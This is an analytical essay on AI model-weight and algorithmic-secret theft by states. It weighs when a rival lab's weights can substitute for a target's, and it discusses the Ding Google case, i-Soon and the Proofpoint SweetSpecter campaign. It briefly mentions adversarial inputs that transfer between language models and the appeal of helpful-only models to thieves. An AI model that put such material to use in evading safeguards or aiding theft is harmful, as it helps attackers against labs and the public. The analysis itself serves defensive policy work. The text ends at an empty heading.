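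In practice, Kimi K3 needs many more chips because it has to keep intermediate results for every conversation in memory. Each conversation can be up to a million tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips together, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Sixty-four H200s would have about 9 terabytes of memory, more than six times the size of the weights, which leaves room to serve many users at once.

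The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of its total, so it does far less calculation than its size suggests. Most of its parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and for each token it uses 16 of them plus the parts that it always uses. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Even a state that has trouble buying chips can probably find 64, so a stolen model's size affects how many copies the state can run more than whether it can run the model at all. Suppose a state has 6,400 chips, and each copy of lab A's model needs 64 while each copy of lab B's needs 32. The state can run 100 copies of A's model or 200 of B's. If each copy of A's model completes 80 translations an hour and each copy of B's completes 60, the state gets 8,000 translations an hour with A's weights or 12,000 with B's.

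In this invented example, the weaker model is worth more to the state because chips are scarce. A's model would be worth more if the state needed one very hard piece of research that only A's model could do, since extra copies of B's wouldn't help.

Real models with similar skills can differ far more than this in running costs. In its July study, AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. Tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which include profit. A thief would pay only for the computing, where the difference is probably smaller.

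### Whose chips and software the model was built for

In principle, any suitable chip can run a model, but the software that runs it quickly is much more specific. Engineers write small programs called kernels for the most frequent calculations and tune them to one type of chip. They also write code that divides the model among many chips and moves data between them.

Labs use different chips. Google runs its Gemini models mainly on TPUs, which it designs itself. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips. OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia chips at the time. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips in data centres and rented out time on them, so a foreign government is unlikely to own many of these and much more likely to have Nvidia chips.

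For such a government, a model that already runs on Nvidia chips should be easier to use. Anthropic and OpenAI must both have software to run their models on these chips, so their engineers have already dealt with any problems that come up there. A thief with only the weights wouldn't have that software, but it would know that the model could run on Nvidia chips. Gemini might need more work, particularly if Google designed parts of it around the strengths of its TPUs.

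The number format of a model's weights can also make it harder to run on some chips. Moonshot says it chose Kimi K3's four-bit format for compatibility with a wide range of hardware. An older chip that can't calculate directly in a four-bit format has to convert the weights as it runs, which takes time, or store them in a larger format, which takes more memory. A lab that runs its model only on its own chips has less reason to choose a format that works well on others.

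A thief who stole a model's weights would miss the kind of help that Moonshot gives people who download Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 69 of them use a new method of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to others. Standard software couldn't run this method efficiently without new code. Moonshot published its own kernels and a library for communication between chips, according to The Decoder, and recommended three free programs for serving the model.

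They also get a configuration file with settings that the weights don't contain. For instance, it tells the model to choose 16 experts for each token, and it gives the constants in one of the model's formulas. A thief with only the weights could count the 896 experts but would have to experiment to find out how many to use at a time. A closed model with a conventional design would leave the thief less to guess, and would probably be easier to run with free software than a more capable model with an unusual design.

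US export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese companies increasingly use domestic ones, such as Huawei's Ascend. Chinese engineers would have to adapt any American lab's model to run on these domestic chips. They have more experience moving software from Nvidia chips than from TPUs, so OpenAI's weights would probably take them less time to adapt than Google's. A Chinese intelligence service with a small supply of Nvidia chips could avoid this by reserving them for the stolen model.

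Such delays can cancel out a lead in capability. In the earlier example, A's model was 4 months ahead of the best free model and B's was 2 months ahead. If the attacker used the weights from the day of the theft, A's were worth 8 in total and B's were worth 2. The table shows what happens if the attacker can still run B's weights immediately but has to do extra work before running A's.

| Extra delay for A's weights | Value of A's weights | Value of B's weights | Ratio of B for A |
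|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 2 months | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

If A's weights take two extra months of engineering to run, they are as valuable as B's, and if they take three, B's are four times as valuable. An attacker could shorten the delay by hiring people who have run similar models or by using AI to write the missing software. Using AI may not be reliable yet, because OpenAI's own agents still often fail at complex coding for inference.

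## What does a lab know that a rival's weights do not reveal?

The lab that built a stolen model will soon have a better one. To keep up without stealing again, the attacker would have to know how the lab builds its models. The stolen weights reveal only a little of this, and a rival's weights reveal even less. The attacker would have to get the rest from the lab itself or from another lab that has discovered the same things.

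### What counts as an algorithmic insight

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND defines these insights as new techniques and know-how that make AI systems substantially better in some way, such as more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the ideas and the practical details of making them work. It leaves out the weights, raw training data and anything that is already common knowledge in the field. RAND sorts insights by the stage of a model's life that they improve:

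- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost all language models now use.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
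- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts some text and a large one checks it, which can be quicker than having the large model write every word.

RAND consulted 20 experts for the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. It also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature. The study is stronger on how insights leak than on how valuable they are, because the 20 experts knew far more about security than about AI research, which only one of them listed as an area of expertise. RAND also chose not to estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do.

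### A model now or better models later

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight does not give an attacker a model that is ready to run, but the attacker can use it in several generations of its own models. RAND concludes that some insights are in certain respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

A thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to build models with a stolen training method. A state without them might still sell the method to one that has them. China, which has several strong AI companies, could use the method itself. North Korea has capable hackers but no AI lab near the frontier, so it would probably get more from a finished model.

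RAND illustrates the difference with RLHF. A thief who had learned the core techniques before they were published wouldn't have gained a model, but could have greatly improved every language model it trained afterward. But the history of RLHF suggests that a thief in 2017 might have had to wait almost as long as everyone else to benefit. Researchers published the basic method that year, and OpenAI's paper on using it to make language models follow instructions came out in 2022. Anyone could read about the idea during those years, but few had a language model good enough for it to help.

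The substitution ratio depends on whether the attacker wants a model or the methods used to train it. If it wants lab A's training methods, lab B's weights are nearly useless, even if B has the better model. B's methods could still be a good substitute for A's, depending on how much the two labs' knowledge overlaps and how much of that knowledge the attacker already has.

### What the weights disclose

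Weights reveal most of a model's architecture, the design of its network. The file consists of large tables of numbers, and their sizes and arrangement show how many layers the model has and roughly how they fit together. RAND acknowledges that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. If a lab had invented a better kind of layer, a thief could study it and use it in their next model.

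| Knowledge | What a thief can learn from the weights |
|---|---|
| Size and layout of the network | Most of it |
| Settings used to run the model | Some, with experiments |
| Training data | Passages the model memorised, and hints about the rest |
| Order and length of the training stages | Very little |
| How the lab graded the model's work during reinforcement learning | Hints from the model's behavior |
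| Training software | Almost nothing |
| Experiments that failed | Almost nothing |

The last row may be more important than it looks. One theme RAND tracked in its discussions with experts was the value of knowing what doesn't work. Suppose a lab tries 100 changes to its training method and keeps five. A thief with the weights gets the combined result of those five but doesn't know what they were. It also doesn't know about the 95 the lab rejected, so its researchers may spend months trying them.

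Researchers have recovered some training data from weights. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. However, the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books. Memorised text also reveals little about what the lab would most like to hide, such as how it chose and filtered its data.

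The same year, John Morris and colleagues tried to find substitutes for hidden training data. They used a model's weights from before and after a round of fine-tuning to pick documents similar to the hidden ones from a large public collection. In a test on sorting news articles, a model trained on the chosen documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. A thief could perhaps use this method to imitate a small part of a lab's training, but it would need weights from before and after that part, and a frontier lab's full training data is vastly larger.

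Weights could reveal much more if a lab trained the model on its own internal documents. A thief might then get descriptions of the lab's methods by asking the model. Labs have a reason to do this, because a model trained on the company's code and past experiments would be a better research assistant. They may limit such training to models that only staff can use. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 did especially well at diagnosing problems that the company's staff had encountered, but this doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on internal documents.

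If a lab did build such a model, its weights would be harder to replace with a rival's. The thief would get both a capable model and some of the lab's secrets. Another lab's internal model might be just as capable, but it would contain different secrets.

### What a secret is worth

RAND cites an estimate that makes it possible to put a rough price on a secret. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, on average. A technique that halves it once is therefore worth about eight months of algorithmic progress. More generally, a technique that divides the required computing power by k is worth

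8 × log₂(k) months

This is how long a developer with a fixed number of chips would normally wait for the same improvement. But frontier labs keep adding computing power, and RAND also cites an estimate that the amount used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Over a year, five times as much computing power used 2.8 times as efficiently has the effect of 14 times as much. At that rate, effective computing power doubles about every 3.1 months, so a technique that doubles it once is worth about that much of the frontier's overall progress.

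| Reduction in computing power needed | Months of algorithmic progress | Months of overall frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 16.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 26.6 | 10.4 |

The last column is the right one to compare with the capability gaps between models, because both reflect growth in computing power. Free models are roughly 3 to 6 months behind the best public ones. A state lab at the level of the free models could close much of that gap with one technique that halved its training costs, if it had enough chips for a large training run.

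We can also compare such a technique with stolen weights. In the earlier example, weights with a 4-month lead over free models had a total value of 8, because the lead shrank steadily to nothing over four months. A technique worth 3.1 months keeps its full value until the developers of free models find it too, so its total value exceeds 8 if that takes more than about two and a half months. This comparison overstates the technique's value, because it ignores the time and money the thief must spend training a new model before getting any benefit. For a state that can't train one, the technique is worth only what another state would pay for it.

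These estimates depend heavily on the eight-month figure, which is an average over a period that ended three years ago. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, the same technique is worth only four months of algorithmic progress. A technique may also save the thief less than it saved the lab if it works less well with the thief's network design or chips. RAND calls how well a technique carries over to other settings its transferability.

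### How long a secret lasts

A thief benefits from a secret only until it would have learned the technique anyway. The best-known test of how long that takes is OpenAI's method for training reasoning models, which OpenAI did not explain in detail when it released its first ones in September 2024. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1 and a paper describing its method. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from early 2025, that DeepSeek's approach was similar to what OpenAI had demonstrated a few months before. Both labs used reinforcement learning to get the model to reason at greater length before answering.

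If DeepSeek's method was close enough to OpenAI's, one of the most valuable secrets in AI lasted little more than four months after the release of the first product that used it. OpenAI must have known the method for some time before that release, so it kept the secret for longer than that in total.

Other secrets may last longer still. A small improvement to training might leave no visible sign, so rivals wouldn't know that there was anything to find. Reasoning models, by contrast, are RAND's example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Anyone who tried OpenAI's model could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered, and its test scores showed that this worked. RAND thinks some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

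DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though Brundage hadn't seen conclusive evidence that it did. Even if it did, this probably wouldn't explain the whole result. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Chinese AI researchers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress comes only from theft. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

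A rival that knows the basic idea may still need a long time to make full use of it. A pseudonymous writer cited earlier suggested that Anthropic's faster progress from late 2025 came from the same change in training that had sped up OpenAI's in 2024. If so, Anthropic took about a year longer to acquire the practical know-how than DeepSeek took to acquire the basic idea. This is only one possible explanation for Anthropic's progress, but it is a reason not to assume that rivals learned everything OpenAI knew about reasoning models within four months.

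Staff also take secrets with them when they change labs. Toner says that researchers frequently carry these secrets in their heads, and that they are often only a few sentences long, or even one. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes the same point. The simplest secrets probably spread fastest this way. Nobody can remember a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, though a former employee might know enough to help rebuild it.

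Two leading labs probably know many of the same simpler secrets, and an attacker that wants one of these can target either lab. The labs are less likely to have the same large, complicated systems. RAND found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so some of the shared secrets could be among the most valuable.

### Why a thief might want both labs' secrets

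An attacker that has stolen the best model gets little from a second one that can do mostly the same things. But the second lab's secrets may still be very useful, because techniques from different labs can often be combined.

Suppose labs A and B each know six techniques, and each technique reduces the computing power needed for training by 20%. They share four of these techniques, and the attacker already knows two of the shared ones. The attacker can then learn four new techniques from each lab, two of which the other lab also knows.

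| What the attacker steals | New techniques | Months of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| A's secrets | 4 | 10.3 |
| B's secrets | 4 | 10.3 |
| B's secrets after A's | 2 more | 5.2 more |
| Both labs' secrets | 6 | 15.5 |

The substitution ratio of B's secrets for A's is 1, so an attacker that can't steal A's secrets loses nothing by stealing B's instead. An attacker that has already stolen A's would still have good reason to steal B's, though the second theft would be worth less if the techniques interfered with each other or if two of them solved the same problem.

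Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the labs' secrets overlap. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that many companies could build fairly good models because researchers had published nearly everything until a few years earlier. Now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected a few American ones to get far ahead, unless their secrets leaked.

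The leading labs are still close together in capability, and free models trail them by months, so no lab's secrets have yet given it a large, lasting lead. The labs may keep finding the same things, but leaks would also keep the gaps small, and so would labs using more chips to make up for worse methods. The small gaps therefore don't show that the labs know the same things.

### The Ding case

People have already stolen AI companies' secrets. In 2023, a hacker took what Toner classes as algorithmic secrets from OpenAI's internal messages. The best-documented case is a theft from Google. A court examined what the thief took, so the case is a useful test of whether another company could have supplied the same thing.

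The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

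The documents described the computing systems that Google uses to train and run large models:

- Google's own TPU chips and the systems built around them, as well as its systems that use graphics chips
- The software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- The software that coordinates thousands of chips so that they work as one supercomputer
- A network card that Google designed for fast communication inside these supercomputers

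The Justice Department's account mentions no model weights and no recipe for training a particular model. Only some of the material would count as algorithmic insights under RAND's definition. Software for training a model across thousands of chips fits that definition well, but chip designs fall under computing hardware, which RAND treats separately.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft convictions.

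On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

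Other companies had systems that did the same job as Google's. Reuters reports that Amazon and Microsoft also design their own chips, and that Google meant some of the allegedly stolen designs to give it an edge over them and reduce its reliance on Nvidia. A Chinese company that wanted general knowledge of how to build a large AI supercomputer could have learned a lot from any of these firms' secrets. But Amazon's documents wouldn't have helped much in copying a Google design, because the parts of each system are designed to work together.

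Ding didn't have that choice, because he worked at Google and took what he could reach there. An equivalent elsewhere makes little difference to a thief who is already inside a company.

It is also unclear how much the documents would have helped. Toner says that chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The software would have been easier to reuse, although someone would have had to adapt it to other chips. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. If that is true, nobody has tested how useful they would be to a competitor.

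### Should labs protect weights or secrets first?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that labs' secrets needed the strongest protection years before their weights did. He thought China would have gained little from stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model until shortly before he wrote, without knowing how OpenAI built the model. But he thought the labs were already developing the techniques they would later use to build far more powerful systems.

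Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing these secrets would be worth at least as much to China as having ten times as many chips. By RAND's figure, a tenfold saving in compute equals about 27 months of algorithmic progress. He contrasted this with US export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. The US government was accepting large losses for American chip companies to impose that cost, while weak security at the labs could let China gain an equal or greater advantage.

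Brundage argues that weights are better to protect than secrets. Someone can memorise a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, so Brundage suspects it would be too costly to protect most secrets. Weights are enormous files, and almost nobody, including most of a lab's own researchers, needs direct access to them. A lab can let people use a model while making it very hard to move the weights out of the data centre. He also points out that secrets are valuable only because they help someone make better weights or use weights more effectively, and that both require chips, which governments can control to some extent.

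Toner says people in the field broadly consider frontier weights the highest priority. RAND doesn't rank weights against insights, and suggests that a lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. RAND's experts largely agreed that strong protection for secrets would disrupt research, but disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption.

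Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about keeping secrets. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the key details of a breakthrough, even if many more knew the basic idea. He compared labs to quantitative trading firms, where an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy the firm's advantage, yet these firms still manage to keep their secrets. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms may face less effort from foreign intelligence services. RAND's report also gives Brundage some support, since it predicts that security at the highest levels will require isolated facilities and limits on travel and remote work.

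The two positions overlap. Brundage thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a time, and Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start work on weight security immediately because it would take years. They differ mainly over whether a lab can keep its secrets without giving up too much. Brundage's point about chips is strongest if the expected thief is a state that can't train its own frontier models, and weaker if it is China, whose companies can use a stolen technique to train new weights themselves.

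Aschenbrenner's worst fear was that China would steal the weights of a model that could automate AI research and use it to catch up, even from far behind. Models are much more useful for research now than when he wrote. A thief with a good enough model could use it to look for new techniques and for ones the lab had kept secret. The thief would still have to repeat many of the lab's experiments, which would take a lot of chips.

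## Which attackers want any frontier model, and which want a particular company's?

If a rival's model would satisfy a hacking team's orders when the team can't steal the target lab's, the team is a capability-seeking attacker, which accepts any model good enough for its purpose. Otherwise, it is a company-tasked attacker, because either its orders name the company or it is after something that only the company has.

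Orders can name a company for poor reasons. Suppose a general wants a model that can find flaws in power-station software, and an official turns this into an order to steal OpenAI's weights because OpenAI is the lab he has heard of. Anthropic's weights might serve the general just as well, but the hackers have no authority to steal them. If they fail at OpenAI, they can't switch to Anthropic until somebody realises that its weights would do and issues a new order. Such an attacker is company-tasked at first and may become capability-seeking months later.

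### States that would take any good model

The simplest capability-seeking attacker is a state without a strong lab of its own. It can already download free models, so it would steal weights to get a skill that those models lack. Any company's model would do if it has that skill and the state can run it.

Such a state might prefer a version of a model that was never trained to refuse dangerous requests, because it would need less retraining. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls these "helpful-only" models and notes that they are common among frontier labs, which use them for research and safety tests. The state could therefore still choose among several labs to steal from.

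Other states want to help their own AI companies catch up. They could give stolen weights to domestic developers to study and distill, and they might want weights from more than one lab. Chinese companies already seem to distill models from several American labs. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of large-scale distillation. The agencies said the companies used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and tried to extract the best capabilities of each.

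These companies did not steal weights, but a state that wanted weights for the same reason might plan from the start to steal them from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped it, the state would miss out on whatever Claude does best, but it would still try to steal OpenAI's weights.

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. Toner was more cautious in April, when she told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. If she is right, stolen American weights would help Chinese industry but would not be essential to it.

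### Why Russia, North Korea and China would value the same weights differently

Russia and North Korea have no lab near the frontier, so their best alternative to theft is usually a free Chinese model or an account with an American lab. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign that used Claude. A group that loses its accounts has an extra reason to want model weights, though not necessarily Claude's.

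Both countries are also short of advanced chips, so they would benefit most from tasks that need only a few copies of a model, such as finding flaws in a particular piece of software. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the government, so a small improvement in their skills could pay for itself quickly.

Either country could also steal weights to sell. Banerjee assumes that only countries in the race to build the most advanced AI would buy them. The thief's choice of lab would then depend on what the buyer lacked, and the most likely buyer is China.

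China is in a different position because its own models are better. In the earlier example, lab A's model was 4 months ahead of the best free model and lab B's was 2 months ahead. Suppose a Chinese agency can also use an unreleased domestic model that is 1 month ahead of the free one.

| State | Months gained from A's weights | Months gained from B's weights | Ratio of B for A |
|---|---|---|---|
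| Russia or North Korea | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| China | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Having a domestic model makes both labs' weights less useful to China, and it makes B's a worse substitute for A's. But China still wants the leading model rather than a particular company's, so if B overtook A, it would want B's weights instead.

China could also do more with stolen weights than Russia could. If it could run ten times as many copies as Russia, and every copy were equally useful, A's weights would be worth 30 to China and 4 to Russia. China also has many more engineers who could use a stolen model to improve China's own models.

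### China's mixed motives

Lohn explained in his April testimony that the Chinese government has reasons both to steal American AI and to avoid it. China blocks American AI services with its Great Firewall and promotes domestic chips even when this causes shortages. The US loosened its export controls on AI chips in late 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China hadn't yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn suggests that the Communist Party may fear depending on technology that another country could cut off in a crisis.

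Yet Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and the government has tempted or coerced AI researchers into moving to China. Lohn thinks stealing AI technology could both strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence.

A government that wants to be self-sufficient could ban American AI services and still want the weights of American models. A Chinese lab with a stolen copy of Claude, for example, wouldn't depend on Anthropic the way a customer does, because Anthropic couldn't switch the copy off.

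The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries depend on them, backed by state policy and capital. The committee was arguing for an American alternative, so it had a reason to emphasise the threat. But if the committee is right, China mainly needs its own models to be good and cheap, and it could achieve that by learning from any leading American model.

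Some of China's concern seems to focus on one company. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) reported in August that China promotes open AI in public but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model it can't access.

A month later, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), described Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

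The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence service, so Chen's article is probably the best public clue to how the ministry sees the labs. It suggests that the ministry worries more about models' hacking skill than about Anthropic in particular. Still, Chen was writing about threats to China in a government journal, and the ministry's list of targets may be quite different.

### Aims that tie an attacker to one company

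Lohn gave one such aim when he said that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. This is less true now because anyone can use Fable, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still the same underlying model. A Chinese agency could learn a lot about Mythos from an ordinary Fable account, although Fable's safeguards would block much of the hacking and biology testing that the agency cared about most. It would learn nothing from the account about models that Anthropic keeps internal.

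OpenAI's weights would give only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's newest model can do. If the two labs' models have usually matched each other, OpenAI's newest model provides a rough estimate. That estimate would be badly wrong if Anthropic had just made a breakthrough, which is what a worried government would want to find out.

A state might also learn enough from brief unauthorised use. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the US restricted exports of Mythos partly because it feared a China-linked group had gained access to the model. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (2026) relays the same report, so the two articles don't corroborate each other. If the group did have access, it could have tested the model without holding the weights.

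#### Software flaws and code-breaking methods

One lab's list of undisclosed software flaws can partly replace another's. Lohn says that Anthropic hasn't released its full list because the number of flaws has overwhelmed the company too. An attacker that wants a way into as many systems as possible could use another lab's list, since that would also contain many unfixed flaws. An attacker that needs a flaw in a particular product might not find one there.

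China could also want Anthropic's list for defence, to learn which Chinese systems are vulnerable to the flaws on it. OpenAI's list would help with this only where the two companies had found the same flaws.

The same problem applies to the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. According to Mehta, US officials revealed that the companies' software could break some encryption standards that protect financial systems, communications and sensitive national security information. If both companies found the same weaknesses, a thief could get what it needed from either one; otherwise, the choice depends on which encryption the thief wants to break.

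A thief could also target the US government, which may hold some details of the weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to it. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a state could also search for them itself, and it now knows they exist. If a rival's model could rediscover them, stealing that model's weights would be a substitute for stealing the secret. The secret will lose value as organisations replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

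Publication removes the motive altogether. Anthropic published the cryptographic attacks it announced in July, so nobody needs to steal those.

#### The model an opposing government uses

An army may want to study the model that an opposing army relies on. With the weights, it could run the model in private as often as it liked, to learn which reports the model misinterprets or what it tends to recommend in a crisis. The army would need the same version that its opponent uses, because results from even a newer model by the same lab could be misleading.

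A rival's weights would be nearly useless for this, except that they might reveal a weakness the two models share. Researchers have found that inputs designed to fool one language model sometimes fool others, but the attacker couldn't be confident that an input would work without testing it on the real model. If the opposing government uses models from several labs, the attacker also has to know which office uses which.

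#### Customers' data

Some attackers want users' data rather than the model. Lohn warns that people now tell AI systems things they would once have told only a therapist or a spouse, and that a thief could use records of these conversations to coerce them. Companies are also putting their working knowledge into a form AI agents can read, which makes it easier to steal.

Customer data from one lab can substitute for another's only if the same person or company uses both labs' products. If better security at OpenAI stops a government from stealing a dissident's ChatGPT conversations, stealing from Anthropic won't help unless the dissident also uses Claude. The government would probably go after the dissident's phone or email instead.

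Training data is different because outside suppliers hold much of it. Toner describes an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which provides training data to leading American labs. Hackers took four terabytes, much of which could probably help train advanced models. A state that wanted such data might find one supplier a more useful target than any single lab.

#### Sabotage and research plans

Whether a saboteur can switch labs depends on what it hopes to achieve. A state that wants to slow down the leading lab gains little by damaging one six months behind. If it wants to frighten the public or investors away from American AI, attacking any well-known lab might work. If it wants to corrupt a model that a particular government uses, it has to attack the company that supplies that model. In every case, the saboteur must be able to change the lab's systems, not just copy its weights.

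A lab's research plans include what it will train next, when it expects to finish and how many chips it has reserved. A spy would learn little from OpenAI's plans about when Anthropic will release its next model. The plans would be more useful to a government that wanted to know roughly how fast American AI will advance, since the leading labs are close in capability and need many of the same resources.

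### How orders reach hackers

There appears to be no public record of an order to steal from an AI lab, but one criminal case shows how Chinese agencies have directed other thefts. i-Soon, a company founded in Shanghai in 2010, hacked for the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which handles policing. In March 2025 the FBI announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers.

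The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* makes allegations about events from about 2016 to 2023, and none of the victims it describes is an AI company. It is still useful because it distinguishes between thefts that officers ordered and thefts that i-Soon committed before trying to sell what it had stolen.

Some orders named the victim. In December 2016, Wang Liyu, an MPS officer in Chengdu, directed i-Soon to attack the website of a New York publication opposed to the Communist Party. In July 2018, an MPS officer told the company to break into the email of a Texas organisation that promotes religious freedom in China. i-Soon tried again in 2019, and an officer repeated the order in June 2020. The ministry apparently did not accept another organisation as a substitute in those two years.

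i-Soon also chose victims itself. In 2022 it stole emails from the New York State Assembly and offered them to several MSS branch offices. To attract a buyer, it used an email to the Assembly from members of a religious organisation that China bans. On another occasion, two employees identified a list of organisations that had criticised the Communist Party, and the company later attacked one of them. Any organisation on that list might have produced something to sell, much as any of several labs might serve a capability-seeking attacker.

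A theft on speculation could also lead to an order. Between 2022 and 2023, i-Soon gained access to about 200 email addresses at a large American religious organisation. When it tried to sell this access to the two ministries, at least one office became interested and gave the company further directions.

i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus, which sometimes operated independently. It would therefore be a mistake to ask which type of attacker China is. One bureau could want any model that is good at finding software flaws, while another wanted a particular dissident's conversations with ChatGPT. If OpenAI became impossible to rob, the first bureau could turn to Anthropic and the second couldn't.

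The prices in the indictment suggest that few contractors would steal a frontier model without an order. i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading cyber power can cost up to $10 million. A contractor that spent $10 million would have to sell 134 inboxes at $75,000 each to recover it.

Banerjee's figure of $100 million for stolen weights is ten times the cost, but the contractor would earn it only if it found a buyer before free models matched the stolen one. A contractor without a buyer lined up is more likely to steal a lab's emails, and may not know what they are worth until it has read them.

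Officers who order a theft in advance can spend more, but they have to decide what they want when they place the order. They may know much less about AI than the hackers or the labs' competitors do. A sensible order can be out of date a year later, and the hackers may have no incentive to point this out if their pay depends on completing the order.

### The Proofpoint case

In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described a campaign that looked like the work of an attacker assigned to target a particular company. It reported that a group Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported the same finding.

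Proofpoint didn't name the organisation. It was probably OpenAI, which disclosed in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had targeted its employees without success.

Proofpoint thought the group was likely after non-public information about generative AI. The emails mentioned an AI tool, and the sender wanted to reach "technical personnel". But Proofpoint could not connect the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Its only evidence of a Chinese link was traces of the Chinese language in the group's tools and files.

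Proofpoint also suggested that the hackers' motive might be US limits on Chinese access to generative AI, which could lead them to target people who had that access. Reuters reported on May 8, 2024, that the US government was working on such limits. Proofpoint first observed the malicious files on the same day, so the news report probably didn't prompt the campaign. The policy still could have, since the Chinese government may have expected it for some time.

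None of this shows whether the group wanted weights, research secrets or something else, or why it chose this organisation. An officer may have named it, or the group may have wanted any leading lab's secrets and started with the most famous one. Proofpoint notes that almost all the email addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be publicly available, so the group could also have chosen this organisation partly for convenience.

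The group's other targets, in the handful of campaigns Proofpoint had seen since November 2023, included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government organisation. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found signs that attackers using the same malicious software had also targeted Latvia's foreign ministry. Different groups can share software, so these may not all be the same people. If they are, AI was only one of several subjects they worked on, as it might be for a contractor with many customers.

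### Mixed aims and hidden orders

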